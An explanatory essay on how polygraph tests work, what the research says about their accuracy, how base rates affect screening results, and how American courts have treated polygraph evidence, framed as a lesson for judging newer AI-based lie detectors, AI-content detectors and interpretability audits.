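# What the polygraph record teaches about relying on unproven AI detection tools

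## What does a polygraph test measure, and how is a detection tool judged?

A polygraph records several of a person's bodily functions at once while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the recordings whether the person is telling the truth. The measurements behind it date from the early twentieth century. American police forces, employers and security agencies adopted the test although scientists never reached a consensus that it works. In April 2025 the FBI confirmed that it was testing employees to find out who was leaking to the press (Michigan Public, *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers*, 2025). The Pentagon also uses polygraphs to find leakers. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA to warn against the certainty that the tests can appear to convey.

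The polygraph test is a detector, meaning a tool that gives a score or verdict on whether something hidden is present. Newer detectors use AI or examine it. Lawmakers, courts and employers must now decide whether to rely on these detectors before anyone has established how often their verdicts are right, as earlier generations had to decide about the polygraph.

### What the instrument records

A polygraph uses simple sensors. In a 2026 experiment, *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, the equipment included two pneumatic sensors that tracked breathing at the chest and abdomen, a standard arm cuff for blood pressure and pulse, and two finger electrodes for the skin's electrical activity, which changes with sweating. A seat pad recorded movement.

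These channels measure bodily responses, not lying, and polygraph examiners do not claim otherwise. They hold that certain responses are stronger during deception than at other times. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of the evidence, lists the conditions for this to work. Lying must produce a distinctive state of mind, such as fear of detection. That state must change the body in ways the sensors pick up, the scoring must reflect those changes, and nothing unrelated to lying may produce the same pattern. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a truthful person may fear a false accusation.

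People also differ a great deal in how strongly their bodies react, so an examiner can learn nothing from the size of a single reaction. Every polygraph technique therefore compares one person's reactions to different questions, though the techniques vary in which questions they compare.

### The comparison question test

Examiners worldwide most often use the comparison question test, which older texts call the control question test. Suppose someone has stolen a ring from an office desk, and the police ask an employee to take this test.

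The test starts with an interview, which the National Research Council says lasts 30 minutes to two hours, sometimes longer. The examiner explains the procedure, asks about the employee's health and goes through the test questions in advance. Some are relevant questions about the theft itself, such as "Did you take the ring?" Others are comparison questions about misdeeds in general, such as "Have you ever stolen anything?" Nearly everyone has, but the examiner conducts the interview so that the employee will feel pressed to answer no, and will then be lying or at least uneasy. In a variant called the directed-lie test, the examiner tells the employee to answer the comparison question falsely.

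The examiner also tries to convince the employee that the machine works. In a common demonstration, the employee picks a playing card, or a number between three and seven, and then denies having picked each of the options while the machine records. The examiner reads the chart and announces which denial was the lie. In some versions, the examiner has rigged the deck and already knows the answer.

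*Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* (Heo and Hwang, 2025) describes the recording that comes next as a series of 10 to 12 yes-or-no questions lasting about five minutes. Neutral questions such as "Is today Monday?" are mixed in with the relevant and comparison questions, partly to absorb the reaction that almost everyone has to the first question. The examiner usually runs the series more than once.

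To score the chart, the examiner compares the reaction to each relevant question with the reaction to a nearby comparison question and scores the difference. *The Utah Numerical Scoring System* (1999) describes a widely used method that scores each bodily measure from +3 to −3, with a positive score when the comparison question drew the larger reaction. If the employee sweated far more at "Did you take the ring?" than at "Have you ever stolen anything?", the sweating might score −3. A slightly larger rise in blood pressure might add −1, and breathing that did not differ would add 0, for a total of −4 on that question. The examiner adds up the scores across questions and charts. A total far enough below zero counts as a sign of deception, one far enough above zero as a sign of truthfulness, and anything in between as inconclusive.

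Examiners rarely stop at a bad score. They may tell the employee that he seems to have a problem with the question about the ring, ask him why, and test him again. The National Research Council therefore distinguishes the test (the recording and its score) from the examination, which also includes all the questioning around the test and is largely an interrogation.

The method depends on a guess that a thief will worry most about the question about the ring, while an innocent employee will worry most about having to deny ever stealing anything. But the innocent employee can also see which question could get him fired. Critics have long argued for this reason that the test lacks a proper control and flags too many truthful people, and *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* repeats this criticism. The older relevant-irrelevant test is even weaker, because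 it compares the accusation only with questions that threaten nobody, such as "Is today Monday?"

### The concealed information test

The psychologist David Lykken proposed a different test, which is meant to detect recognition of facts that only the culprit would know, rather than lying. *It's a match!?* gives the example of a bank robber whose companion waited outside in a car. The examiner asks how the robber fled, and offers a train, a bike, a taxi, a car and a bus. The five answers are equally plausible to an innocent person, but someone who took part should react more strongly to "car".

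That makes the wrong answers a real control and lets examiners calculate the chance of a false positive. If an innocent person's largest reaction falls at random among five items, it will land on the correct one one time in five, and on the correct one in all four of four separate questions about one time in 625. The comparison question test doesn't allow this calculation, because nobody knows how strongly an innocent person should react to an accusation.

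Japan is the only country that uses the concealed information test widely in criminal investigations. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) reports that about 100 Japanese examiners use it in some 5,000 cases a year and do not use the comparison question test at all. The examiners first ask the suspect what he already knows about the crime and drop any question he can answer. They also replace items that might matter to him for some other reason, since a man who has just bought a watch may react to "watch" in a list of stolen goods. They then read the items aloud 20 to 30 seconds apart, usually going through each list three to five times in a changing order.

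The test works only if investigators know details of the crime that the culprit noticed and remembers and that nobody else has heard. A newspaper story or careless interview can spoil the test by revealing them. An agency that wants to know whether any of its staff might be spying has no specific crime to ask about.

### Known incidents and screening

A specific-incident test, like the one about the ring, concerns a single known event. Examiners give a screening test to many people, without a known event to ask about, to find the few who pose a risk. The questions therefore have to be vague, such as "Have you released classified information to any unauthorized person?" One employee may remember carrying a badly wrapped report out of a secure area for a minute and feel uneasy, while another who did the same may think nothing of it.

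This vagueness also makes the test's accuracy hard to judge. Among the first 2,000 people whom the US Department of Energy screened, 85 reacted strongly enough to need further testing, and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted minor infractions. Some officials took the 85 admissions as proof of high accuracy. But the programme's stated purpose was to find serious breaches, and the National Research Council pointed out that by that standard all 85 were false alarms, unless some were hiding something worse. Employees with clean charts might well have admitted just as much if anyone had put the same pressure on them. The Council found no stable agreement on what the screening test was meant to be accurate about.

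Employers who screen job applicants want to predict future behavior, but the examiner can ask only about the past. Screening therefore also relies on the assumption that a person who lies about old drug use, for example, is more likely to betray secrets later. The Council found neither a well-developed theory nor suitable evidence for that assumption.

### Validity, reliability and utility

Validity is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. Reliability is how consistently it gives the same result when repeated. An airport X-ray machine is reliable if it shows the same shape each time the same bag goes through, and valid only if the shapes that operators take for weapons really are weapons.

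A reliable test can still be invalid, and polygraph research shows how easily people confuse reliability with validity. In laboratory studies of the Utah scoring method, the totals that different scorers gave the same charts correlated at more than 0.90 on average, according to *Utah Numerical Scoring System*. This means the scorers read the charts in much the same way, but it doesn't establish that the charts reveal lies. Testing that requires ground truth, or independent knowledge of who was lying, which a second expert's reading can't provide. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* states that when a reviewer disagrees with an examiner, the disagreement shows only that their opinions differ and does not demonstrate an error.

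Even good results against ground truth cover only the kinds of people and tricks that researchers tested. Trusting a method beyond those cases requires a tested explanation of why it works. Engineers know how materials show up in an X-ray image, so they can predict whether the machine will catch a weapon disguised in a new way. The polygraph has no comparably well-supported theory, which matters most for trained spies, because researchers cannot easily recruit them for studies.

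A test can also have utility, which is the benefit that comes from people's belief in the test, whether or not it is valid. A sticker advertising a burglar alarm, for example, may deter burglars from a house that has no alarm. In a 1978 experiment that the National Research Council describes, researchers gave students advance information about a test and later asked them whether they had received any. Thirteen of the 20 students wired to a fake lie detector admitted that they had, compared with one of the 20 students questioned without the machine.

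So a confession during a polygraph examination is weak evidence that the polygraph works. The FBI gave about 27,000 pre-employment examinations between 1994 and 2001 and judged more than 5,800 applicants deceptive, but almost 4,000 of those cases involved something the applicant had admitted. Belief in the test can also produce false confessions. In another experiment, 17 percent of people who saw a faked strong reaction to a question about a petty theft confessed to the theft, though they had stolen nothing. The polygraph also becomes less useful for getting confessions as people learn that the test is poor.

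### The numbers that matter

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, which for a lie detector means the share of liars it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more liars but also flags more truthful people. Choosing it is a matter of policy because the choice depends on which mistake does more harm.

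AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's accuracy across all possible cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, and polygraph researchers call the area under it the accuracy index. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random true case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A test with an AUROC of 0.8 would pick out the liar in 80 percent of pairs made up of one liar and one truthful person, but it may still make many errors in practice. In the National Research Council's illustration of such a test, a lenient cut-off catches half of the liars and flags 12 percent of truthful people, while a strict one catches 88 percent of the liars and flags half of the truthful.

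What the person who fails the test most needs to know is something else: how likely is a flag to be right? This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of true cases among everything tested:

positive predictive value = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, f is the false positive rate, and b is the base rate. The numerator is the share of all tested people whom the detector flags correctly. The denominator adds the share it flags wrongly.

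If 10 of 100 people are lying, a test with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 flags 8 of the 10 liars and 9 of the 90 truthful people. Of the 17 people flagged, 8 are liars, so the positive predictive value is 47 percent. If only one person in 100 is lying, the same test's positive predictive value drops to about 7 percent, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags are truthful.

The percentage of correct verdicts, the figure advertisers most like to quote, hides all this. If one person in 100 is lying, a detector that clears everyone is right 99 percent of the time. Examiners can also raise their percentage by calling hard cases inconclusive and leaving them out of the count. In nine datasets from the US Defense Department's polygraph institute, the share of tests without a verdict ranged from zero to half.

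### Three newer detectors

The same measures apply to three kinds of AI tool. An AI lie detector is software that uses a person's face, voice, eyes, body or words to judge whether they are lying. Critics cited in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) say this idea lacks scientific backing. An AI-content detector judges whether AI made a text, image, recording or video. An interpretability-based audit examines an AI model's internal states as well as its outputs, for instance to find out whether the model is being deceptive. Like the polygraph, all three infer a hidden fact from an indirect sign, such as a tremor in the voice, a pattern in the wording or a pattern of activity inside the model.

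## How accurate is the polygraph?

When a test concerns a single known event, polygraph examiners can tell liars from truthful people better than chance. Nobody knows how much better, because the studies disagree widely and probably overstate accuracy. There is almost no direct evidence on how accurate the polygraph is for screening. Reviewers reached broadly these conclusions in 1983, 2003 and 2019, and the polygraph profession disputes them.

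### The 1983 review

In 1983 the Reagan administration moved to let federal agencies use polygraphs much more widely, to investigate leaks and to screen staff with access to secrets. A House committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, whether the test was valid. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), the office's report, drew on 10 field studies of real criminal cases and 14 laboratory studies that simulated crimes. All 24 tested the comparison question technique.

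In the field studies, examiners correctly identified an average of 86 percent of guilty people and 76 percent of innocent people. In the laboratory studies, the averages were 64 and 58 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment counted inconclusive results as failures, which lowers all these figures. Results also varied widely between studies. Examiners correctly cleared 94 percent of the innocent people in one field study and 12.5 percent in another. The Office concluded that no single figure could describe the test's validity.

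The Office found only four relevant studies of screening, and none measured validity for the uses the administration had in mind. The intelligence agencies pointed to a 1980 survey that rated the polygraph the most productive method of background investigation. But the survey measured utility rather than validity, and nobody had independently verified its cases. The CIA said it had classified research that supported the polygraph, but the Office did not review it. No one had studied how well the test works in leak investigations, for which the FBI and the Pentagon have recently used it.

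### The 2003 review

Twenty years later, after a controversy over alleged spying at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, the Department of Energy commissioned a much larger review from the National Research Council. The council's committee found 194 studies and set minimum conditions for using them. For example, researchers had to know who was lying from evidence other than the polygraph, and the people scoring the charts could not be told. Only 57 studies met the conditions and gave usable numbers, and most of those fell below the standard that American science agencies normally expect of research they fund.

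Nearly all the usable evidence came from laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, some volunteers committed a mock crime, such as a staged theft, and examiners then tested them along with others who had done nothing. This design supplies ground truth, because the researchers know who did what. The National Research Council extracted 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations. The median AUROC was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. Seven sets of field results, covering 582 tests, had a median of 0.89.

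Luck is unlikely to explain results far above 0.5 in so many experiments. But the results again varied widely. Among studies with a false positive rate of about 10 percent, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 percent. The committee found no explanation in the studies' size, quality or source of funding. Newer studies gave no better results than older ones. Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests, with medians of 0.88 and 0.85, but chance could explain the difference.

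The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can separate lying from truth-telling at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought these figures overstated accuracy in real investigations. Experimenters use skilled examiners, follow one procedure and test people soon after a clear-cut event, whereas police examiners vary in skill and question all sorts of people about events that may be months old. For much the same reasons, new medical diagnostic tests seldom perform as well in everyday use as in their first trials.

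Examiners often argue that the polygraph is more accurate in real cases than in experiments, because a criminal who fears prison should react more strongly to the relevant questions than a volunteer with little to lose. But an innocent suspect fears prison too. The committee cited evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe them guilty. Only one of the experiments it reviewed had stakes that mattered to people's lives outside the room, and that experiment was too small to settle the matter. People who deliberately try to beat the test may lower its accuracy further.

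### Confessions as ground truth

Field studies avoid the artificial setting, but researchers then have to find out who committed the crime, usually from a confession by the suspect or somebody else. As the previous section explained, examiners press people who fail the test to confess, so the test result influences which cases researchers can later confirm.

In a hypothetical example from the National Research Council, police test 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail and 100 pass, so the test's true sensitivity is 67 percent. Of those who fail, 30 percent go on to confess, but only 10 percent of those who pass do, because the police press them less hard. That gives 60 confessions from people who failed and 10 from people who passed. A researcher who studies only these 70 confirmed cases will report a sensitivity of 86 percent (60 of 70). The study leaves out the other 230 guilty suspects,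 including 90 whom the test missed.

The psychologist William Iacono applied this reasoning to an extreme case in a 1991 thought experiment, in which a polygraph test no better than chance produces a field study showing high accuracy. To see how, suppose an examiner tosses a coin for one burglary suspect after another until somebody gets tails, then interrogates only that person. If he is the burglar and confesses, the "test" was right about him. His confession also clears the earlier suspects, who all got heads, so the "test" was right about them too. If he is innocent and doesn't confess, the case stays unsolved, and the researcher never learns of the mistake.

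*Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), a reply in the profession's journal, *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment*, objects that Iacono seems to have worked backwards to find assumptions that would give this result. The objection has some force, because a thought experiment can show that a bias is possible but not how large it is in practice. The National Research Council couldn't estimate its size either. Better field studies could, for instance if examiners recorded exactly when each admission came, or if researchers showed the examiner a dummy chart and kept the real one for scoring. The council's committee found no field experiments of any kind in the research on polygraph validity.

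### The profession's case

Polygraph examiners have long claimed very high accuracy, although the claims have come down over time. One reviewer, Abrams, put it at 98 percent in 1973, 91 percent in 1977 and 88 percent in 1989. The American Polygraph Association later required its members to use techniques supported by published evidence, starting in 2012. For tests meant to be used as evidence, it required average accuracy of at least 90 percent, with no more than 20 percent of results inconclusive.

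A committee of the association combined 38 studies covering 3,723 examinations to find out which techniques qualified. Gougler, Nelson and colleagues reported in *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (2011) that decisions were correct 87 percent of the time overall and 89 percent in tests about a single issue. They concluded that the polygraph was "highly accurate" but not nearly perfect.

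Those percentages leave out inconclusive results, which made up 11 percent of the single-issue tests. If examiners were right in 89 percent of the other tests, they were right in about 79 percent of all the tests. The percentages also leave out two techniques with reported accuracy above 99 percent, which the committee treated with suspicion. The people who developed and owned these techniques also ran the studies and took part in them. In one small study, the researchers dropped one of the six truthful participants after he made a false confession. Gougler and colleagues also accepted that relying on confessions could inflate accuracy, and noted that the only study in their collection limited to confessed cases reported near-perfect results.

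Iacono and another psychologist, Gershon Ben-Shakhar, answered the 90 percent claim in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), a review of the research since 2003. They agreed that the comparison question test does better than chance, but found that its error rate was still unknown and that the quality of research had changed little. They also accused the test's supporters of misrepresenting the National Research Council's 2003 review as support for their claims. The Council had warned that its accuracy index was not a percentage of correct verdicts.

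Two years later, Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) published the fullest defence of the test, *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*. They gathered 138 sets of results with 11,053 decisions, and more than 40 percent of these sets were too recent for the 2003 review. Their main measure was the correlation between a person's actual guilt and the examiner's verdict, with inconclusive verdicts placed halfway between "truthful" and "deceptive". The correlation was 0.69, which they convert to an AUROC of 0.91. Handler worked for Converus, a company that sells lie-detection tests, and Honts had researched the polygraph since 1980.

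Honts and colleagues argue that, contrary to what critics say, laboratory experiments understate how well the polygraph works when people have something real to lose. The correlation was 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies. But within the experiments alone, offering volunteers a reward or penalty made no statistically significant difference (0.66 with one, 0.61 without). Field studies also differ from experiments in more than the stakes. Honts and colleagues themselves call the methods of the field studies "disturbingly invariant" because almost all of them depend on confessions. Selecting cases by confession could produce the same gap, and their data cannot show which explanation is right.

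Two field studies established who lied in another way, through paired testing, in which examiners test two people whose accounts contradict each other, so that at least one must be lying. Their correlations of 0.80 and 0.72 were close to the average for field studies, which Honts and colleagues take as a sign that confessions have not badly distorted the results of the other field studies. This is the profession's best evidence on the point, but it comes from only two studies, and the method is disputed. *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (Ben-Shakhar and Iacono, 2021) replies to Ginton, who developed the method.

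Even if the profession's averages are right, they don't describe every agency that uses the test. Honts and colleagues cite testimony by an FBI polygraph instructor that the bureau cared far more about missing liars than about accusing truthful people, and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts had earlier estimated that under this policy 83 percent of innocent people would be interrogated.

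More recent work hasn't settled the argument. The 2026 experiment described earlier, *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, again used a mock theft. Its polygraph examiner gave a concealed information test rather than the more common comparison question test. Heo and Hwang used deep learning to score polygraph charts, but better scoring can't correct for an innocent person who reacts strongly to an accusation.

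### Looking for ten spies

The dispute over averages matters much less for screening, because spies are rare. The National Research Council illustrated this with 10,000 imaginary government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an AUROC of 0.90, higher than it thought real polygraph tests achieve, and calculated the results at two cut-offs.

| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
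| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The strict cut-off catches eight of the ten spies, but the agency must investigate 1,606 people to find them, a positive predictive value of about 0.5 percent. With the lenient cut-off, nearly all the loyal employees pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. Only 2 of the 41 people who fail are spies, or about 5 percent. An agency could truthfully advertise this version as more than 99.5 percent accurate, although it misses most of the spies.

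The polygraph profession's own figures barely change the result. Honts and colleagues give a pooled sensitivity of 88 percent and a false positive rate of about 16 percent, though they distrust these averages because the studies used different cut-offs. In the same workforce, a test this accurate would flag about nine spies and 1,570 loyal employees, so roughly 0.6 percent of those flagged would be spies.

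Real screening is probably less accurate than any of these figures, because almost all of them come from tests about specific incidents. The National Research Council found only one field study of actual screening that was relevant to accuracy, and it was flawed. Four experiments imitated screening, but they still gave the liars a recent mock crime to lie about.

The same test is far more informative when many of the people tested are guilty. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by people who had worked on the 2003 review, gives the example of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. The strict cut-off would flag about 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones, so about 83 percent of those who fail would be guilty. That could help a detective decide whom to investigate next, but the article concludes that it still leaves reasonable doubt about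 guilt. *Lie Detection*, a review of lie-detection methods, likewise places their accuracy well below the standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### What the 2003 review recommended

The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it in screening employees, but the Department of Energy continued to use it. The council accepted that screening probably has some utility, because it may deter misconduct, discourage risky applicants and prompt admissions. But it found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a fake one they believe is real. It also warned agencies that a programme that fails very few people can't be counted on to catch spies, even if it is a useful deterrent.

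The committee worried most about overconfidence among the officials in charge of security. Many of them believed that an employee who passes has been "cleared". In the example above, an employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test and about a 1 in 1,245 chance after passing at the lenient cut-off, so the agency has learned almost nothing. If it then relaxes its other precautions, it may be less safe than before. False alarms can also drive out skilled staff, and money spent on polygraphs can't go to other protections.

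The committee advised that if agencies screen anyway, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and never be the sole basis for action against an employee. Doctors similarly follow a positive screening test for a rare disease with a more accurate test. Security agencies have no such second test for lying, so they have to follow up with ordinary investigation.

The National Research Council also wanted independent scientists to evaluate any lie-detection technique before an agency relies on it. It expected sellers to present good results from one group of people as proof that a technique works in general, and it listed what agencies should ask for instead. Those who give and score the tests should not know who is lying. Researchers should check any scoring system on people other than those they used to develop it. They should also account for everyone tested, including the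 hard cases, and report how often liars pass and how often truthful people fail, preferably at several cut-offs.

The committee's last concern was who does the research. The Defense Department's polygraph institute both trained examiners and sponsored studies of whether their test worked. The committee heard reports, which it did not investigate, that agencies had suppressed findings and removed researchers from their posts. Two agencies also failed to supply unclassified studies it had requested. The committee found no sign that studies funded by polygraph agencies gave more favourable results, but that comparison could not include unreleased studies. It recommended giving a substantial part of future research to an organisation with no operational role in lie detection and no commitment to any one technique, with outside review and open publication wherever security allowed.

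## Why did most courts exclude polygraph results, and where were they admitted?

American appellate courts have mostly kept polygraph results out of criminal trials since the 1920s, but some trial judges admitted them anyway, and some states allow them if the prosecution and the defence agree beforehand. Weiss, Watson and Xuan (2014), in *Frye's Backstory*, counted 29 states that always exclude the results, 15 that admit them by agreement and one, New Mexico, that admits them routinely.

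Judges gave two main reasons for excluding polygraph results, often in the same ruling. The first was that nobody had shown the test to be accurate enough. The second was that deciding who is lying is the jury's job, a reason that would exclude even an accurate test.

### Frye and the blood pressure test

The best-known ruling, in the Frye case, concerned a forerunner of the modern polygraph. William Moulton Marston, a psychologist and lawyer trained at Harvard, believed that lying raises blood pressure in a recognisable way, and he measured it with an arm cuff while questioning people. In an army experiment with a made-up theft, he reported judging 34 of 35 suspects correctly from their readings, while the officers who questioned them judged 26 correctly. He also tested 20 criminal defendants in Boston and reported that later evidence had confirmed all 20 verdicts. *On Evidence*, Jill Lepore's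 (2015) history of the Frye case, describes a 1918 investigation whose results he did not publish. Marston had tested 18 black messengers to find out who had stolen some surgical instruments, and the test failed.

In 1922 Marston was teaching legal psychology in Washington. Two of his students, both young lawyers, were defending James Frye, a 22-year-old black man accused of murdering a prominent doctor. Frye had confessed to the police but later withdrew the confession, saying he had expected a share of the reward money. Marston tested him in jail and concluded he was now telling the truth. The lawyers asked the trial judge, Walter McCoy, to let Marston testify.

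McCoy refused to admit the test. He said Marston had tested Frye in June, but the jury had to decide whether Frye was telling the truth in court in July, and jurors could judge that by watching him. McCoy would consider the test once it was as well developed as the telephone. He added that if there was any science in it, the court ought to test every witness.

McCoy claimed to have spent less than five minutes on Marston's papers, but he found a flaw in the Boston study. In one case, Marston seemed to treat a judge's later decision as support for his own verdict, and McCoy asked whether the judge had acted on the test or on other information. If the judge had acted on the test, his decision was not independent evidence that the test was right.

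The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder, and McCoy sentenced him to life in prison. In December 1923 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction in *Frye v. United States*, a 669-word opinion. The court held that a scientific technique must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs" before an expert can testify based on it. The judges thought Marston's test did not yet have that standing among physiologists and psychologists. They cited no scientific studies, did not explain how to measure acceptance, and never mentioned Marston by name. Lepore found that federal agents had arrested Marston for fraud while the appeal was being prepared, and she suggests that this may explain why the opinion is so terse. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

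Courts across the country gradually adopted the general acceptance rule. The rule has the advantage of leaving scientific questions to scientists, but the result depends on which scientists the court asks. In 1927 the legal scholar C. T. McCormick published a survey of 88 American psychologists about whether deception tests were accurate enough for courts to consider. Of those who replied, 18 said yes, 13 said no and seven were doubtful. Edwin Boring of Harvard, who said no, suspected that Marston's success was due more to Marston himself than to his test. A survey of people who gave such tests for a living would probably have had a different result.

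### The test that was "100 per cent" accurate

In July 1937, a man with a revolver robbed a delicatessen in Queens, New York, of $35. The owners identified Raymond Kenny, who was on parole for a similar crime, and a jury convicted him. He faced at least 30 years in prison. Then two women who had seen the robber escape came forward and said he was taller and bigger than Kenny (Burnett, 2018, *Truth in the Skin, and Beyond*). The judge ordered a new trial.

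Before the second trial, Kenny took a test given by Walter Summers, a Jesuit priest who headed the psychology department at Fordham University's graduate school. Summers had invented the "pathometer", which measured electrical changes in the skin. The judge's ruling in *People v. Kenny* (1938) records his evidence that he had classified 268 of 271 people correctly in a laboratory trial. He believed the device did even better with real suspects, because their emotions were stronger, and called it "100 per cent efficient and accurate". He said further investigation, the outcome of the trial or a confession had borne out his findings in all 49 criminal cases he had worked on. For the reasons already given, neither a confession nor a jury's verdict reliably confirms such findings.

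The prosecutor accepted that the device had scientific value but objected that it had not gained general acceptance. The judge admitted the results anyway. He pointed out that courts had once refused fingerprints and X-rays too, and that they now heard handwriting experts and psychiatrists who often contradicted each other. Summers, the pathometer's inventor, had told him that its results left no room for disagreement. The judge treated this claim, the most extravagant one made about the test, as a reason to admit the results, although it rested on Summers's own testimony.

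The jury deliberated for more than nine hours and acquitted Kenny. The lawyer Morris Forkosch later polled the jurors. None said they had relied on the test alone, but six considered it conclusive proof and five accepted it without question.

Prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Later that year the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, upheld a trial judge's refusal to let a murder defendant take the same test. It found no evidence in the record of *People v. Forte* (1938) that scientists generally recognised the pathometer as effective. Kenny's case was unusual, but John Reid, a leading polygraph examiner, wrote in 1954 that trial judges had admitted results over objections in many cases that nobody appealed. Published appellate rulings therefore understate how often juries heard this evidence.

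### Admission by agreement

As a compromise, some courts admitted polygraph results if the prosecution and defence had signed a stipulation before the test, agreeing that the jury could hear the result whatever it was. Leonarde Keeler, who had developed a portable polygraph, gave a test in 1935 that a court treated as admissible, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Lie Detectors Don’t Work as Advertised and They Never Did* (2017). Arizona's supreme court made admission by stipulation a formal rule in *State v. Valdez* (1962), and other states copied it.

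An agreement between the two sides arguably makes the test more accurate. The psychiatrist Martin Orne pointed out that a guilty client has little to fear from an examiner hired by his own lawyer, who will keep a bad result quiet. If the polygraph depends on fear of detection, such a client is more likely to pass. A lawyer can also order several tests and reveal only the one the client passed. An agreement signed in advance removes both problems and gives each side a reason to insist on a competent examiner.

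But these benefits depend on the polygraph working. Two people can agree to settle a dispute by coin toss and be bound by the result, even though the toss has nothing to do with who is right. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State v. Dean* (1981), quoted a commentator who described stipulations as a gamble that courts permit the parties to take. By signing a stipulation, the parties give up their right to challenge the basic theory of the polygraph, so the court may never hear evidence about whether it is valid.

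### Two states that changed their minds

In *Commonwealth v. a Juvenile* (1974), Massachusetts's Supreme Judicial Court allowed polygraph results under strict conditions, though it agreed that the test lacked general acceptance. A boy convicted of causing a death had passed a polygraph test given by two examiners he had chosen. The trial judge found the test convincing but believed that only a higher court could change the rule against it. Under the ruling, the defendant had to ask for the test, understand the right to refuse it and agree in advance to let the jury hear the result. The trial judge had to scrutinize the examiner's qualifications, the defendant's fitness for testing and the methods used. Both sides could cross-examine the examiner.

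The court called this a "cautious first step" and warned that experience might lead it to reject the polygraph altogether. Four years later it narrowed the rule. The jury could hear a result only if the defendant testified, and could use it only to decide whether to believe him.

In 1989 a trial judge in two child sexual abuse cases held a four-day hearing on the polygraph. He found it accurate enough to keep using, but he thought juries could weigh it properly only after hearing experts argue at similar length, and he questioned whether that was worthwhile. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided in *Commonwealth v. Mendes* (1989) that it was not. Experts still disagreed widely about the test's accuracy, and their estimates for innocent people ranged from 53 to 92 percent. The experts in the case agreed that it wrongly failed innocent people about twice as often as it wrongly passed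 guilty ones. The court ruled that 15 years of trying the polygraph in court had been long enough, and it excluded the results from criminal trials even when both sides had agreed to admit them. The chief justice dissented and called the decision superficial.

Wisconsin also began allowing polygraph evidence in 1974, but for a weaker reason. In *State v. Stanislawski*, a rape case, police examiners had concluded that the defendant was truthful and the woman accusing him was not. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that the polygraph had gained scientific recognition since *Frye*. It cited expert opinion and widespread use by banks, insurers, police and the armed forces, but widespread use is not evidence of validity. The court also repeated a story that another man's confession had vindicated the test in *Frye*. Lepore's research doesn't support this. Officials rejected Frye's repeated requests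 for a pardon, and he died without clearing his name.

Wisconsin adopted Arizona's four conditions:

- The prosecutor, the defendant and the defence lawyer must sign an agreement.
- The judge may reject the result if the examiner is unqualified or tested the defendant under poor conditions.
- The opposing side may cross-examine the examiner, including about possible errors.
- The judge must tell jurors that the result shows at most whether the defendant was telling the truth during the test, and that they decide how much weight to give it.

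Arvid Dean's case showed how little these conditions could achieve. The police accused him of leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. He signed a polygraph agreement before he had a lawyer, and the examiner concluded that he was lying. At the hearing on whether to admit the result, neither the judge nor either lawyer asked about the examiner's competence, the procedure or the accuracy of the polygraph. The judge admitted the result because Dean had signed the agreement, and a jury convicted him.

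The conditions also gave prosecutors a veto, because a defendant who had passed a test could not use the result unless the prosecutor had signed an agreement beforehand. In *McMorris v. Israel* (1981), a federal appeals court held that a prosecutor could not block important evidence this way without giving a proper reason. It assumed that Wisconsin considered polygraph results reliable once both sides had agreed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied in Dean's case that the federal court had misread its rule, which rested largely on consent, and that it had never decided whether the test was reliable. It overturned Dean's conviction and refused to admit results under any agreement signed after 1 September 1981. It concluded that the conditions had not made the evidence reliable enough or sufficiently protected the fairness of trials.

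### New Mexico's rules

New Mexico went further than either state. Its supreme court dropped the requirement for an agreement in *State v. Dorsey* (1975), and by 1989 it was the only state where a party could introduce polygraph results as of right. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court observed that New Mexico's court had not asked whether scientists accepted the test.

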